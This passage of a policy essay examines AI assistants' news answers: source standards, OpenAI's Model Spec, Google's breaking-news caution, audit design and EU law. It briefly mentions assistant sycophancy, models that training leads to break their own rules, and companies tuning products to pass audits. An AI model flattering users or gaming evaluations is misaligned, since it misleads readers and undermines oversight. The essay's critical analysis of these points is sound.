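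> Three children were injured when the roof of the town's swimming pool collapsed during a lesson on Tuesday evening. Cuts to maintenance caused the collapse. Emergency services are at the scene.

A good answer would make each outlet's name a link:

> I found no reports of a lesson or of injured children. The fire service told the regional broadcaster that the pool was shut and that the injured were contractors. By 7.30 this morning the hospital had treated four people, one with serious injuries. The *Courier* reported three at 10.40 last night, and the number may still change. Nobody has established the cause. One councillor blames cuts to maintenance, and the council has ordered an inquiry.

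The correction comes first because many people read only the first line. The times let readers see that three and four are probably an early count and a later one, not conflicting claims. The good answer also links to the *Courier*, which did the first night's reporting, and doesn't present the councillor's accusation as fact. If the fire service turns out to be wrong about the contractors, the answer will still accurately report what the service told a reporter that morning.

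The good answer is two and a half times as long as the poor one, which is a drawback on a phone. It also makes more claims, so it has more chances of error, although some of the extra claims are safer, since "three at 10.40 last night" stays true when the count rises. A product short of space could show the first three sentences and offer the rest on request.

### What broadcasters and AI companies ask for

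The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) is the nearest thing to an industry standard. The broadcasters based it on the faults their journalists found. It defines a good answer by much the same criteria as their audit and lists 38 ways an answer can fail, 14 of them about sources.

Most of the nine rules have a counterpart in the toolkit, which is stricter about sources. It treats a missing affiliation as a fault, as when Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on President Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that he was a cousin of the American vice-president, JD Vance. It also faults answers with too many links, such as one about the Myanmar earthquake in which Perplexity gave the Norwegian broadcaster 19 links and used three. None of the 38 headings specifically covers mistakes in the user's question, although one on sensitivity to wording, which includes sycophancy, comes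 close.

In the October 2025 version of its published rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to have no agenda, which rules out "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". By default, they should describe the significant views on a disputed subject and give each one space according to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. They should not avoid a topic merely because it is controversial. But OpenAI asked for citations only "when appropriate", while the broadcasters want a source for every key claim.

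OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current version, dated 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around five values. One is honesty, including about what the model is uncertain of (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Objectivity remains a strong default. Users can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess that they want one (林, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, 2026). If models followed this rule, it would prevent the personalised, flattering news that some people fear.

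The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. This is a serious weakness for news. The 2025 version's easy example about whether tall people may play sport doesn't help much with a question the broadcasters asked, whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute.

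Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. On political subjects, Claude is meant to give balanced information and be reticent about its own opinions, partly because one model talking to so many people could make their views more alike. Google has published a similar default for the Gemini app, which is meant to give several points of view on divisive subjects unless the user asks for a particular one.

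These documents describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the rules, that training sometimes teaches them to break one, and that the text is usually up to three months ahead of the models. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models comply. OpenAI found broad improvement over time, though a small part of it comes from judging old models by newer rules. Publishing the tests is useful, but OpenAI is still assessing its own models against rules it wrote.

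### Leaving breaking news alone

Google withholds AI Overviews from many searches about breaking news and shows its Top Stories row instead. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026) gives the example of British searches about the Iran war, where searches for the latest events produced no Overview but searches for background did.

The restriction makes sense because early reports change most and audits have found the most errors in fast-moving stories. In the collapsed roof example, a reader would see the *Courier* and broadcaster reports side by side, each labelled with its source, and could pick the later one. But nothing would correct the reader's belief about the lesson unless a headline happened to.

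Google hasn't applied the same caution to Gemini, which answered questions about the day's news in the tests by the broadcasters and by Suzgun and colleagues. So the company treats a developing story as too risky for a summary at the top of a search page but acceptable for a conversation. It may reason that someone who opens an assistant has asked for an AI answer. But choosing an assistant doesn't make someone better at spotting an outdated figure.

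As a compromise, assistants could show dated links first, with a short text below them, for the first day or so of a story. Auditors could test this by asking about an event one hour, one day and one week after it happens.

### Who should check

Public audits work best when repeated. The EBU calls continuing, independent monitoring essential because the products change quickly. But detecting a change between audits can take many graded answers. Suppose 20% of an assistant's answers have a serious accuracy problem and a later version cuts this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, auditors would need about 900 graded answers from each version. The broadcasters graded about 680 from each assistant. Answers to the same 30 questions also tend to share faults, so the real requirement is higher.

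Auditors should reuse some questions in each round so that results are comparable. They should keep the other questions new and secret until publication, or companies could tune their products to the test. Two people should independently grade a sample of the answers, and the auditors should publish how often the two graders agree. An audit run jointly by journalists, fact-checkers and academics would be harder to dismiss than one run by any of those groups alone.

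Audits can measure how often a product fails on chosen questions, but not how many people received a particular wrong answer, because only the companies hold those records. Without revealing anyone's conversations, companies could publish totals such as the number of news answers by country and language, the outlets cited and the clicks each received. Google's new duties in Britain cover some of this, but the figures go to publishers, each for its own links, and no other AI company has to supply any.

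Regulators could also use citation data when they review media plurality, meaning whether the public has enough independent sources of news. According to Carragher and Carley, regulators have usually counted licences, circulation or revenue within their own countries, using their own definitions. Carragher and Carley's open dataset of 9,761 outlets would allow comparisons between countries. Its ownership records matched an American newspaper directory for 73.5% of the sites the two had in common, and those matching sites received 91.9% of the traffic. Many of the errors involved recent sales, so a regulator would have to check those by hand.

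A review should weight citations by how much people use AI for news. In the four-outlet example, if the assistant accounts for a tenth of the public's news, the concentration index rises 3%, from 3,000 to about 3,090. If it accounts for half, the index rises 18%, to about 3,540. On current figures for deliberate use, assistants' choice of links justifies monitoring more than intervention.

The usual case against concentrated ownership also applies only partly to AI summarisers. Carragher and Carley found that, across 55 countries, journalists reported more pressure from owners where ownership was more concentrated, with a modest correlation of 0.32. An AI company that often cites a newspaper doesn't own it and can't give its editor orders. But it influences which newspapers people see, and editors may start writing for its ranking system.

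Assistants fall furthest short of newspapers on corrections. A company could add a note to saved conversations that contained a serious error, though some users would dislike having their old questions searched. A public list of errors that reached many people would be easier to keep and would help outsiders most. A label that only warns of possible mistakes is easier still, but it doesn't show users which sentence to doubt.

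### What European law requires

No European law requires a news answer to be correct or to link to the original report, though three laws address parts of the problem.

For news answers, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly deals with disclosure. Article 50 requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to mark generated text in a way that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, although in late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing products longer to add the marks. It is unclear whether an answer to one person counts as published. An AI Overview shown to thousands looks more like publication, but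 Google already labels those.

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has designated Google Search and Bing, so their owners must assess the risks these services pose to elections, public debate and media pluralism, act to reduce them, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties plausibly cover the AI summaries on their results pages, which would give auditors a way to get the usage data they lack. A stand-alone assistant has the same duties only if the Commission designates it, which rules out assistants below the user threshold.

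The European Media Freedom Act, which has applied almost in full since August 2025, requires EU countries to have rules for assessing how media mergers affect pluralism, including online. An AI company can change which outlets its product cites without triggering an assessment, because that isn't a merger. The Act also gives news outlets some protection when a very large platform restricts their content, but it gives them no right to appear in an AI answer or to have their work summarised accurately.

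If an assistant falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person can turn to defamation or data protection law. A reader who gets the wrong death toll for an earthquake has little comparable recourse. That is probably right for a single mistake, but it leaves a gap when a product gives a million people the same wrong number.

### Objections to setting rules

**Governments could use the rules to control answers.** A regulator that can punish inaccurate answers about the economy or a war can pressure companies to favour the official version. States can influence answers even without that power, as scripted articles in China's press have done. Companies may not resist. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promised that adapting a product to a place would not override principles such as objectivity, except to comply with the law. It also promised to be more open when local laws change how its models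 behave.

The best protection is to let regulators enforce procedures and leave judgements of truth to independent auditors. An official can check whether a link works, whether a figure has a date and whether a company publishes its corrections, without deciding who is right about a war. A rule that assistants must correct false premises requires someone to decide which premises are false, so it should be left to public audits, which carry no fines.

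**No summary is neutral.** Every short text leaves something out, and choosing which views deserve space is a political judgement. OpenAI's standard relies on acceptance and evidence, and someone still has to judge both. This objection is correct, but it mainly undermines promises of objectivity. An answer that names its sources, dates its facts and attributes opinions to the people who hold them lets readers see some of the selection and look elsewhere. It can't show them a story it never mentions, and the nine rules don't address this. Finding such omissions would require comparing the topics that several products cover.

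**Small companies may struggle to afford audits.** If grading an answer takes half an hour, each round of 900 answers takes 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of one person's work. Google can easily afford that, but it would burden a start-up or the maker of a local-language assistant. Heavy duties could therefore leave readers with even fewer summarisers to choose from. A size threshold like the one in the Digital Services Act would solve most of this problem, and errors in the smaller products would reach few people. Audits that outsiders pay for, as the broadcasters did, cost the small company nothing.

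### What readers can do

Readers can avoid some of the errors assistants make. Adding a date or "this week" to a question makes an assistant more likely to search. A neutral question such as "was anyone hurt at the pool?" avoids planting a false detail that the assistant might accept. Opening one link and looking at its date takes a few seconds and would catch many outdated figures. A newspaper is a better second source than another assistant, which may make the same mistake. During the first hours of an event, going directly to a news outlet is simplest.

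The evidence that teaching people about AI protects them is encouraging but narrow. Orchinik and Rand tested a short notice that cut persuasion by about half. It worked in one experiment about housing policy and another covering 15 political topics, with models from different companies. Some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this did not make them significantly harder to persuade than the general warning alone. A company could therefore show everyone the same notice without working out the slant of each conversation.

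Those participants had to resist arguments, mostly on questions where both sides have a reasonable case. Spotting that a casualty figure is twelve hours old is a different skill. Nobody seems to have tested whether training improves it, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group five minutes' practice at checking dates and links, then showing everyone the same mixture of accurate and faulty news answers. The accurate answers matter as much as the faulty ones, because training that led people to reject everything would leave them no better informed.
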